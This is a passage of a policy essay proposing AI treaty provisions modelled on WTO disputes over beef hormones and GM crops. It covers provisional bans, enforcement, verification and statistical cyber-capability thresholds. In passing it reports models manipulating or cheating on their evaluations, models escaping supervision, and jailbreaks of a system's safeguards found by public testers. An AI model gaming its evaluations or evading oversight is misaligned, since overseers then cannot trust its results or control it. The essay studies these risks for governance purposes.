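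The panel rejected the argument because nobody had properly validated the method and the study covered only oestradiol, not the five hormones under the provisional ban. The panel wanted "a critical mass" of new evidence that challenged the "fundamental precepts" of existing knowledge. The Appellate Body thought this amounted to demanding a scientific revolution. In its view, new evidence from a qualified and respected source needed only to cast doubt on whether the old evidence still allowed an objective assessment. Several of the panel's own experts had expressed such doubts. Dr De Brabander could not say that JECFA's data were bad, only that "you don't know that they are good" until someone checked them with modern methods. Even Dr Boobis, who distrusted the new method, accepted that boys' oestradiol levels were lower than scientists had thought.

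The panel had also used JECFA's assessments as the benchmark for sufficient evidence. The Appellate Body held that an international assessment is evidence that scientists know enough, but that a government can rebut that evidence. A government that wants more protection than the international standard gives may need to study things the international experts did not, but wanting more protection does not by itself make the existing evidence insufficient.

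The ruling has limits that keep governments from reopening every question. Scientists can always do more research, so the possibility of another study does not make the existing evidence insufficient, and neither does a marginal advance. Disagreement among experts doesn't either, since a government can base an ordinary risk assessment on a respectable minority opinion. A government that acts before the evidence is sufficient must identify what is missing and the steps it will take to find it. It need not guarantee results, and in an emergency a tribunal should allow for the pressure the government was under.

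If two of the island's entomologists disagree about whether a familiar fly breeds in mangoes, and each has good data, the government can assess the risk and side with the more cautious one. But if a new trap catches ten times as many flies as the old one, every earlier survey becomes doubtful, and the government can restrict imports while it repeats them. The equivalent for an AI model would be a new way of prompting it, or of connecting it to laboratory software, that revealed abilities the earlier tests had missed, rather than a slightly higher score on a familiar test.

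As with the permanent ban, the Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling on the provisional ban without deciding whether that ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel had made too many mistakes.

### A moratorium that nobody adopted

The EU's other precautionary dispute was about genetically modified crops. In August 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had stopped approving them, according to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law. More than 25 products were waiting for approval, some since 1998, according to USTR. The halt was not written into law. According to InforMEA, a UN database on environmental treaties, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both had blocked approvals through action or inaction. *European Communities* (Howse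 and Horn, 2009) describes a political decision to approve nothing more until governments had agreed on a stricter system.

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the EU argued that it was defending its right to admit such products only after carefully assessing the risks. The panel's 2006 ruling was narrower than either side had wanted. It treated the moratorium as a procedural choice to postpone decisions, not as a health measure, so the complainants lost their claims that the moratorium lacked a risk assessment or discriminated against their products. They won because the SPS Agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel also found such delay for 24 of the 27 individual products, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

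Six member states (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had gone further and banned particular products under a "safeguard clause" in EU law. The WTO (2006) summary reports that all the bans failed because none was based on a proper risk assessment. The states could not rely on Article 5.7 because there was enough evidence to assess the crops. Howse and Horn point out that the EU itself had already assessed them as safe. The second hormones ruling, two years later, gave governments more room to question an existing assessment, but the six states would still have had to name a finding that put the EU's assessments in doubt.

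No party appealed the panel's ruling. According to the WTO (2010), the EU had authorised 34 genetically modified products between the start of the panel and December 2010, but the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August.

An AI regulator could impose the same kind of moratorium by never finishing its tests. A provisional ban comes with a duty to investigate and a review, but leaving an application undecided brings neither. An AI agreement should give regulators a deadline for deciding applications and require a government that needs longer to declare a provisional restriction.

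### What developers did in 2025

AI companies have taken similar precautions without any treaty. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had reached the lower weapons threshold, but it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied stronger safeguards. It could still rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released on the same day in May without the extra safeguards. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and run software by itself, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

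Both decisions would do fairly well under the first three conditions of Article 5.7. The evidence was too thin to settle the question, the companies relied on their own tests, and developers helped fund the trial with 153 novices, which addressed the question directly. The decisions do less well on review, because neither came with an expiry date, and Anthropic was still applying the lower threshold to its models more than a year later. Keeping that threshold may well be correct, because the models have improved so much, but the precaution became permanent without anyone having to show that the original doubt was justified.

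The safeguards also cost the companies little, because both kept selling their models and either could drop its safeguards at any time. A government that restricts a foreign company's model bears little of the cost and has less reason to lift the restriction. It could limit the cost by choosing a lighter provisional rule, such as one that lets vetted customers use the model while the research continues. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the companies' frameworks cover what developers must do as their models improve but hardly address who may obtain them.

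### Too early or too late

Researchers disagree about whether to fix limits in advance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

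Both supporters and opponents raised objections. One was that a red line set too early blocks useful work, while one set too late is useless. Some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. On wording, a forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

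The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, the first author interpreted the transcripts alone, and the interviews are more than a year old. The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave. A provisional clause would not solve the problem of wording, but it would help with timing, because an early restriction does less harm if it expires, and the duty to investigate would provide some of the transparency.

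### How a limit ends

If governments limited AI development as a whole, they would need to know when to relax the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None lays down criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute like the one MIRI proposes. Five of them are:

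| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

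Of these conditions, only progress in preparedness tracks the danger well, and governments would find it harder to verify than most of the others. The conditions that are easier to verify are also open to manipulation. Companies could use the last months before a fixed date to prepare for a burst of training, and somebody who wanted the cap to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a cap that would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. Finke wants the parties rather than the organisation to decide on these conditions, so that the parties find them neither too lax nor too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about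 the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre.

The cap's weak point is that it ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise, so a government that wants to be free of it only has to reject every proposal. If the cap continued by default instead, any government that liked it could keep it for ever. A government that expects to be outmanoeuvred at the end of the five years may not sign, so the parties would have to agree on the default before anything else.

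### A model clause

A clause for a single model is easier to draft, because other governments can go on allowing the model while one investigates. It could read as follows:

1. *Trigger.* A party may provisionally restrict an AI model if the existing evidence does not allow an adequate assessment of a danger listed in the annex. Disagreement among experts does not by itself meet this condition.
2. *Minimum evidence.* The party must publish a test result or a documented incident, from a qualified source, that concerns this model or a less capable one, and explain how it points to the danger. Another party's restriction counts only together with the evidence behind it.
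3. *Duty to investigate.* Within 30 days the party must publish the question it cannot yet answer, the smallest effect that would justify a lasting restriction, and the study it will carry out or commission. The developer must give the access that the common expert committee considers necessary for the study.
4. *Review.* The restriction ends after nine months unless the party reviews and renews it. It may renew the restriction once, for nine months. After that it needs a full risk assessment.
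5. *Proof at the review.* The party must show that it has carried out the study and that the results still leave open an effect of the size it named. The developer does not have to show that the model is harmless.
6. *Approvals.* A party that requires approval before release must decide within 60 days of receiving the test results or use this clause.

Article 5.7 lets a government rely on measures that other members apply, so two governments could cite each other's bans as evidence. The rule about other parties' restrictions prevents this. The United States had a similar worry in the dispute over modified crops, suspecting that the EU's moratorium had encouraged developing countries to restrict the crops too.

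Nine months is a sensible period because Hong and colleagues published their trial about nine months after Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Suppose a government had provisionally restricted the model on its release and named a doubling of novices' success as the effect that mattered. The trial did not rule out a doubling on a typical task, so the government could have renewed the restriction once, but would have needed a larger trial to keep it beyond November 2026.

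The review also has to deal with parties that do not do their share:

| What happened before the review | Result |
|---|---|
| The study leaves open an effect of the named size | The government may renew once |
| The study rules out an effect of that size | The restriction ends |
| The government did not do the study | The expert committee does it at the government's expense, and the restriction lasts until it reports, for six months at most |
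| The developer refused the necessary access | The restriction continues until the developer gives it |

The third row answers Lang's problem by penalising the government for inaction without exposing the public to a danger that nobody has examined.

### Provisional rules that never end

Governments could still turn a provisional restriction into a permanent one. Officials risk blame if they lift a restriction and something goes wrong, but they are rarely blamed for keeping it, especially if the developer is foreign. The EU's provisional ban on the five hormones had been in place for five years when the Appellate Body reviewed it.

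The easiest way for a government to get around the time limit would be to restart it with each new model. Developers release models every few months, so a government could keep a company under provisional restrictions indefinitely without ever renewing one. The limit should therefore apply to each danger and each developer, rather than to each model. But models improve, and a strict rule would leave a much more dangerous successor unrestricted because the government had used up its time on the previous version. A compromise is to allow a new period only if the new model does markedly better on the relevant tests than the one already studied, or if somebody has found a new way of getting dangerous help from it. This follows the Appellate Body's distinction between a marginal advance and a finding that puts the old assessment in doubt.

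### Proof that nobody can give

The opposite failure is a review that the developer can never pass. "Show that the model gives no help" is an example. Suppose that 6 percent of novices succeed at the laboratory tasks without AI. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p to q at the 5 percent significance level, is

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

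To detect a doubling, from 6 to 12 percent, researchers would need about 700 people, 350 in each group. That is more than four times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial, but a government or an industry body could pay for it. To detect a rise of one-tenth, from 6 to 6.6 percent, they would need nearly 26,000 in each group. No trial of any size could show that the effect is exactly zero. The clause therefore requires the government to name the smallest effect that matters before it sees the results. A government that named a tiny effect would have to run the very large study needed to detect it.

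Safeguards raise the same problem. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's protections, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that demanded a system nobody could break would never lift its restriction. It could instead require that an attack take a minimum amount of skilled work.

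The clause suits dangers that researchers can measure in months, but it suits loss of control badly, because no trial can estimate how often a model would escape supervision in conditions that have never occurred. A study that found nothing would reassure only people who were not already worried. After 18 months the government would have no risk assessment and the developer no proof of safety, so the restriction would end by default. Governments that find this unacceptable should not leave loss of control to provisional national restrictions. They could put it in the common minimum, with a fixed term and a vote on renewal, as Finke proposes for the cap on compute.

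## When a party will not comply, and how long it takes

A time limit on a restriction helps only if the government obeys it. The EU's ban on beef from cattle given growth hormones took full effect on 1 January 1989. The EU lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998 and faced nearly twelve years of American tariffs, but it still has the ban.

### The price of keeping a ban

Most of these dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, a report for the US Congress:

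| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The ban takes full effect. The United States puts 100 percent tariffs on $93 million a year of EU goods |
| May 1996 | The United States drops those tariffs, and a WTO panel takes up its complaint. A panel for Canada follows in October |
| February 1998 | The WTO adopts the ruling against the ban |
| May 1999 | The EU misses its 15-month deadline to comply |
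| July 1999 | The WTO lets the United States retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million |
| September 2003 | The EU replaces the ban with a permanent one on one hormone and a provisional one on five |
| November 2008 | The WTO adopts a second ruling, which ends neither the ban nor the sanctions |
| May 2009 | The EU offers a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, and the United States agrees to phase out its tariffs |
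| May 2011 | The United States ends the tariffs early |
| December 2016 | The United States takes steps to bring them back |
| 2019 | The EU reserves most of the quota for American beef |

The European Commission's *WT/DS48*, a page on the Canadian complaint, gives the same two retaliation figures but puts the EU's deadline in May 1998. That must be an error, because fifteen months from February 1998 is May 1999.

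The $116.8 million was the yearly value of European goods that the United States could price out of its market, not a fine. The arbitrators set it to match the beef sales Americans were losing. The United States had asked for $202 million. It imposed 100 percent tariffs on products such as Roquefort, truffles, mustard and chocolate, but exempted Britain, which supported lifting the ban.

American imports of the listed goods fell from about $130 million in 1998 to under $16 million in 2000. Mustard imports fell by only a third, because many buyers paid the higher price. American shoppers and importers therefore bore part of the cost, and an American company that imported Spanish toasted bread sued the US government. The tariffs did not help American ranchers, who still could not sell hormone-treated beef in Europe.

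The cost to Europe was small, at $116.8 million a year, or about 31 cents for each of the 371 million people in the EU at the time. Exporters could also sell some of the cheese elsewhere. Consumer groups and many farmers wanted the ban, so politicians had little reason to lift it to avoid such a small loss.

The second ruling did not settle the dispute. The EU said its 2003 law complied with the first ruling, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their tariffs. The Appellate Body held that the tariffs could continue until a WTO ruling established that the EU had complied, but did not decide whether it had. WTO (2008), a record of the meeting that adopted the ruling, describes disappointment on both sides. The EU disliked having to prove its compliance in a new case before the tariffs could end. The United States and Canada regretted that, after so much time and money, nobody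 had settled whether the new ban was lawful.

### Peace without agreement

In January 2009 the United States announced that it would extend the tariffs to more countries and raise the one on Roquefort to 300 percent. USTR said the aim was to push for a settlement. The two sides signed one in May, before the new tariffs took effect.

The EU kept its ban and in return opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, set at 20,000 tons in each of the first three years and 45,000 in the fourth (USTR 2009). According to a joint statement published by EUbusiness, the United States dropped its plan for harsher tariffs, kept existing sanctions at a level already reduced by $79 million (68 percent), and promised to end them in the fourth year.

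American ranchers who sell under the quota have to follow the EU's rule. Producers sign statements that their animals never received growth hormones, slaughterhouses keep the meat separate, and independent laboratories test tissue samples. Third parties check every stage from birth to slaughter. The United States still says hormone-treated beef is safe, while the EU says it may not be. The ranchers could accept inspection without settling that argument, because the inspectors only check whether the cattle received hormones.

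The deal's flaw was that other countries could use the quota too. Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of it, and in December 2016 the United States began moving to restore its tariffs. It still had that option because it had never entered the deal's final phase, which would have required giving it up. The 2019 revision reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tons for the United States, phased in over seven years. USTR valued the American share at about $220 million a year at first and $420 million at the end. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said that European standards would not change, and the Parliament approved the agreement by 457 votes to 140, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement on the Allocation of a Share*.

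The quota helped American ranchers sell more beef to the EU, which the tariffs had never done. By the EU's figures, these exports averaged $5–6 million a year from 2000 to 2006 and reached nearly $260 million in 2015. The deal does not explain the whole increase, since exports had begun to rise in 2007–2008, possibly because more large American plants had qualified. Both settlements followed a threat of new tariffs, while the tariffs already in place had achieved little for nearly ten years. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest keeping some penalty in reserve.

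Since then, trade relations between the two have moved outside the WTO's procedures. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a deal struck in July 2025, which sets American tariffs of 15 percent on most EU exports and removes EU tariffs on American industrial goods, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The American tariffs cover far more trade than the hormone sanctions did, and no WTO arbitrator set their level. The beef case is still open on paper, and USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* lists its status as "Pending".

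### Rulings that arrive late

The WTO's target for a case is 15 months, including an appeal. The best-known health disputes took longer:

| Dispute | First request for talks to final ruling | Time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones, first case | Early 1996 to February 1998 | About 2 years | The EU kept the ban |
| Beef hormones, second case | November 2004 to November 2008 | 4 years | Nothing until the 2009 deal |
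| European approvals of modified crops | May 2003 to November 2006 | 3 years 6 months | The EU approved 34 products by the end of 2010, but slowly |
| Fukushima fish | May 2015 to April 2019 | Nearly 4 years | Korea kept its import bans |

These cases make the system look weaker than it is. Australia, by contrast, lifted its salmon ban about eight months after losing its dispute, and it opened its market to New Zealand apples after keeping them out for ninety years. Neither case aroused public fear across a continent, as hormones did. Governments could drop AI restrictions after losing a dispute or refuse to, depending on how frightened voters are.

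The delay would do more damage in AI. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, says that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A four-year case would span two to eight cycles, and the tribunal would rule on a model that nobody had sold for years. The losing government could comply without giving anything up, by dropping its rule on the old model and writing a similar one for the new model.

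### When nobody can hear the appeal

Since December 2019, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to leave the ruling pending by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. This weakens enforcement as well as slowing it, because the winner cannot get permission to retaliate until the WTO adopts the panel's report.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they promise to send appeals against one another to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal and normally have 90 days. The first award came in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The arrangement binds only the members that have joined, and the United States has not.

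The United States objected to the Appellate Body's conduct before it began blocking appointments. At the 2008 meeting on the hormones ruling, the United States and Canada accused the body of having "invented rules, procedures and even obligations", in the WTO's summary. Whether or not they were right, any member that distrusted the tribunal could close it simply by blocking appointments, which need every member's consent.

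An AI agreement should avoid this, for example by letting a named outsider, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, fill any tribunal seat that the parties leave empty for 60 days. A government that thought the tribunal was overreaching could then no longer block appointments, and might leave the agreement instead. The parties could reduce that danger by letting a three-quarters majority of them overrule the tribunal's reading of the treaty for future cases.

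### The quieter route

Most disagreements over food safety never reach a WTO panel. The SPS Committee, which includes every WTO member, meets three times a year, and any member can put a "specific trade concern" on its agenda. Governments have raised more than 500 since 1995.

If the mango island starts demanding a certificate that exporters cannot obtain, an exporting country can raise the matter in the committee. The island's officials then have to explain the requirement to the other members, some of whom may have the same complaint. The committee issues no ruling. If the exporting country is not satisfied with the answer, it can raise the concern again at the next meeting or start a formal case.

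The Goods Council's figure of 35 percent fully or partly resolved may be too low, because a government that gets what it wants from such discussions may not report it. Even if the true share is no higher, the discussions take only a few hours of officials' time, far less than a four-year case.

An AI committee would suit complaints such as a government refusing to accept another's tests or changing its threshold without notice. Three meetings a year would be too few, so the committee could work by correspondence, and any concern unanswered after 30 days could pass automatically to the expert body that recommends the common thresholds. This process would be too slow when one government believes a developer in another country is about to release a dangerous model, because people could copy the model before the next meeting.

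### A tariff does not stop an attack

Trade remedies suit cases where a government is too strict with foreign models. If a government blocks a model without good reason, the developer loses a measurable amount of money. The parties could also copy the beef settlement. The restricting government would keep its rule but admit a version of the model without the dangerous abilities, or allow sales to vetted customers. Neither side would have to accept the other's estimate of the risk.

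Retaliatory tariffs work poorly when a government lets its developers fall below the common minimum. Suppose a neighbour of the mango island allows a model that adds $200 million a year to the island's losses from cybercrime. The island could put tariffs on $200 million of the neighbour's goods and use the revenue to pay the victims, but the attacks would continue. If the model instead made it easier to start an epidemic, no quota or payment could make up for the deaths, and nobody could work out a matching level of tariffs beforehand.

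Trade retaliation also works by suspending an obligation that the winner owes the loser. For example, the United States withdrew its promise of low tariffs on European cheese. The direct equivalent in AI would be for the injured government to lift its own safety rules, which would increase the danger to everyone, including itself.

WTO sanctions also do not make up for past losses. The 1999 tariffs did not cover the beef sales that Americans lost while the case was running. Under the same rule, an AI developer that gained a year's lead by ignoring the minimum would keep that lead after losing its case.

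An AI agreement therefore needs penalties that reduce the danger or take away what a developer gains by not complying. The parties could bar that developer from selling any of its advanced models in their markets, and they could stop selling it chips. A sales ban would not keep out a model whose weights are public, but it would cost the developer revenue. Withholding chips is harder to use as a threat, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a sanction already in force deters only if complying would end it.

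The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers more of a reward. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, describes access to civil nuclear power as compensation for states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might similarly offer chips and vetted models to countries that accept inspection. The United States would have to give up some of its technological lead to do this, and so far it has preferred to tighten its controls.

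### Brakes that work before the ruling

If penalties come too late, the parties can agree beforehand on when to stop. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, argues for this. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs and on the development steps that must slow or pause when the signs appear. The pause would come before a model reached the dangerous capability. Her signs include:

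- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in computing power; and
- development practices that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing.

A pause set in advance changes who gains from delay. In the hormones case, the EU kept its ban during the litigation. Under Wagman's scheme, the developer would already have stopped, so its government would want a quick ruling.

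The wording needs work, though, because "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" would cause the same trouble as Korea's description of its level of protection. Two governments could look at the same chart and disagree about whether the sign had appeared. Computing power is the easiest of the five signs to quantify. The share of research done by AI is harder, since developers would measure it themselves and could define research to get the answer they wanted. A false alarm would also be expensive, so each pause should be short, perhaps 30 days, and end unless the expert body confirms the sign.

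Someone must have the power to order the pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving this power to an international network of government AI institutes, which would audit models above a compute threshold and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. This would be quick, but Beijing is unlikely to let a mainly Western network stop a Chinese company, and Washington would be just as unwilling to let a Chinese institute stop an American one. An automatic pause avoids this problem because governments consent to it when they sign the agreement.

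Where no automatic pause applies, the tribunal should be able to order interim measures that preserve the status quo while it considers a case. WTO panels cannot do this, but other courts can. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took about four weeks to order limits on Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna, while the underlying dispute went to arbitration.

An AI tribunal could hold back a model's wider release if the complaining government produced a result above the common threshold on an agreed test. Rivals would be tempted to abuse this. If a model earned $50 million a week, a 100-day hold would cost its developer about $714 million. Making the losing complainant pay that sum would deter poor countries from abusing the process, but also from making genuine complaints. It seems better to allow one request per model, require the test result before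 the hold begins, and let existing customers keep their access.

**Deadlines.** The first hormones case shows where the time goes. Its American panel took 15 months, from 20 May 1996 to 18 August 1997, by the dates in the WTO Appellate Body's report. The appeal took less than four months and the EU's period for compliance another 15. An AI agreement could set these limits:

| Step | First hormones case | Proposed for AI |
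|---|---|---|
| Talks between the governments | About 4 months | 10 days |
| First ruling | 15 months | 60 days |
| Appeal | Under 4 months | 30 days |
| Compliance by a government that was too lax | Not applicable | 14 days |
| Compliance by a government that was too strict | 15 months, missed | 60 days |

Under these limits, a case would take at most 114 days against a lax government and 160 days against a strict one. Both are shorter than six months, the fast end of AMC Insights' range. The tribunal would have to rely on existing tests, since the experiments alone took eight weeks in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Fast rulings will contain more mistakes, so either side should be able to reopen one when new results appear.

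The same limits should apply when a government says it has obeyed a ruling and the winner disagrees. The tribunal should decide within 60 days, and if it does not, the sanctions should lapse. In the hormones case, the disagreement began in November 2003 and no tribunal has settled it.

### Would rivals keep the bargain?

Wagman argues that distrust between Washington and Beijing need not prevent an AI agreement from working. In her view, neither gains from losing control of an AI system, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The agreement has to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice.

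A simple calculation shows how much this asks of the inspectors. Suppose a government scores each outcome. If both sides hold back it gets 10, if both race it gets 0, and if it holds back while its rival races it gets −10. Racing in secret while the rival holds back is worth 8, slightly less than mutual restraint, because a reckless race is dangerous even for the winner. Let q be the chance that the rival is complying. Holding back is the better choice when

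10q − 10(1 − q) > 8q

which means that q must be above 83 percent. Even a government that prefers mutual restraint will therefore cheat if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival is cheating.

If the government values the lead more, so that racing in secret is worth 12 to it, no level of trust is enough to make it comply without a penalty. If it is 90 percent sure its rival will comply, the chance of catching it multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 2.8. With a 70 percent chance of detection, a penalty just over 4 is enough. At 20 percent, the penalty has to be more than 14, which is larger than anything at stake in the example. Better inspection makes each side surer of the other and also allows milder penalties.

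The outlook for inspection is mixed. War on the Rocks notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Disputes over commercial secrets and export controls also played a part. The article considers clusters of AI chips an awkward intermediate case. MIRI's goals for inspectors are to locate the chips, check that they are not doing large-scale training, and certify evaluations of models. International inspectors could pursue the first goal by visiting data centres and counting chips, as American and Russian inspectors did with missiles under the START treaties.

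A limit on computing power depends mainly on the first two goals, while a capability threshold depends on the third, which is harder to meet. AMC Insights contrasts AI with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use, so an inspector only has to check whether it is present. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether what they produced is dangerous.

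The people who can make that judgement are expensive. According to AMC Insights, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But the problem is solvable, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the value of the trade that the United States was allowed to tax in the beef dispute.

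Independent auditors could do some of the checking. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that limits on developing and releasing frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. The beef programme supports the general idea, since auditors on American farms satisfied a government that disagreed with Washington about the science. But a laboratory can test for the chemical a cheating rancher uses, whereas an AI developer could show the auditors one model and keep a stronger one elsewhere.

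*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accounts for deception by grading audits on four levels. The lowest is a check of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand a developer trying to mislead the auditors. Rival governments would need something near the top of that scale. The paper finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in more established industries. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditing methods are also falling behind the systems. For now, auditors could not deliver what a treaty based on capability audits would require, but chip counts could begin sooner.

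The American accord of September 2026 provides for auditors, but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that its one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Six American companies may keep such a promise because Washington can punish them in other ways. China has no such power over them, and would want more than a moral commitment before restraining its own companies.

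Even good inspection could not stop a government that openly decided to race. The EU never hid its hormone ban, and no tribunal could make the EU lift it. A government that wants to race may prefer to leave the treaty. The four months' notice that Finke suggests would then give the others some warning, provided inspectors could keep counting chips until the last day.

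## A worked case: two governments dispute a cyber threshold

Counting chips can show inspectors how large a model a developer could train, but not what the model can do. Governments that agree on a capability threshold also need a test and a rule for reading its results. For cyberattacks, the best public test in spring 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. A model has to complete 32 steps without human help, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the same work would take humans 20 hours.

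Suppose a company in Government B's country sells an AI model, Kestrel, to the public through its servers. Kestrel completes the network in two of ten attempts, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. On 1 June, Government A bans Kestrel, citing its filed limit of $1 billion a year in extra cybercrime. A allows its leading domestic developer to sell a model that failed all ten attempts, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did. Government B objects.

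### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. The table shows the completions that Anterola and colleagues list, plus AISI's first result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with exact 95 percent intervals for the true rate:

| Model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
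| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

The top of each interval is the rate at which a result this poor or worse would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. For a model that failed ten times, it is the p that solves

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which is 0.31. The bottom is the rate at which a result this good or better would happen 2.5 percent of the time.

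Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 below 0.05, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to show that. The upper end of the confidence interval would fall below 0.05 only after 72 failures without a success. The evidence on Opus 4.5 is even weaker, because AISI ran only five of its 15 attempts to the full compute budget. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 0.52.

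GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are also hard to tell apart. Both completed an average of 22 steps, and if the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as two against six would appear about 17 percent of the time. The two Mythos results may also come from different models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, attributes the later result to a newer version.

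### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need extra safeguards once the lower end of its interval is above zero. The number of attempts and the computing budget would be fixed beforehand and the same for everyone. They chose the lower end so that one lucky run would not decide the verdict.

A single success always puts the bottom of the confidence interval above zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed. The lower bound is 0.0025 for one success in ten attempts and 0.000025 for one in a thousand. Any success therefore triggers the statistical rule, so the verdict depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. A model with a true rate of 2 percent has an 18 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and an 87 percent chance in a hundred.

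There are good arguments for the simple rule, though. No model released before 2026 had completed the network, so the first completion marks a real change. Governments can argue about whether the cut-off should be 5 or 10 percent, but not about whether a model finished. One completion also proves ability, unless the model exploited a fault in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so somebody should read the record of a successful run before it counts.

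The alternative is to require the bottom of the interval to exceed 0.05. With ten attempts, that takes three successes, so Mythos Preview crosses the threshold on either test and GPT-5.5, with two, does not. This rule makes the opposite mistake more often. The table shows how often a model would set off each trigger, given its true rate:

| True success rate | Any success in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 6 in 40 |
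|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 84% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |

Six successes in 40 also put the bottom of the interval above 0.05. If a model succeeds one time in five, the rule requiring three successes in ten attempts misses it about two-thirds of the time, and the 40-attempt rule misses it 16 percent of the time. Extra attempts are cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a successful run by a later OpenAI model on a harder network, so 40 attempts at that price would cost about $7,000.

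A treaty could use both rules. Any verified success in the first ten attempts would require the developer to add temporary safeguards and the testers to make 30 more attempts. If at least six of the 40 attempts succeeded, the safeguards would stay in place.

### How much computing to allow

A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) it may use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million might therefore succeed with a larger budget.

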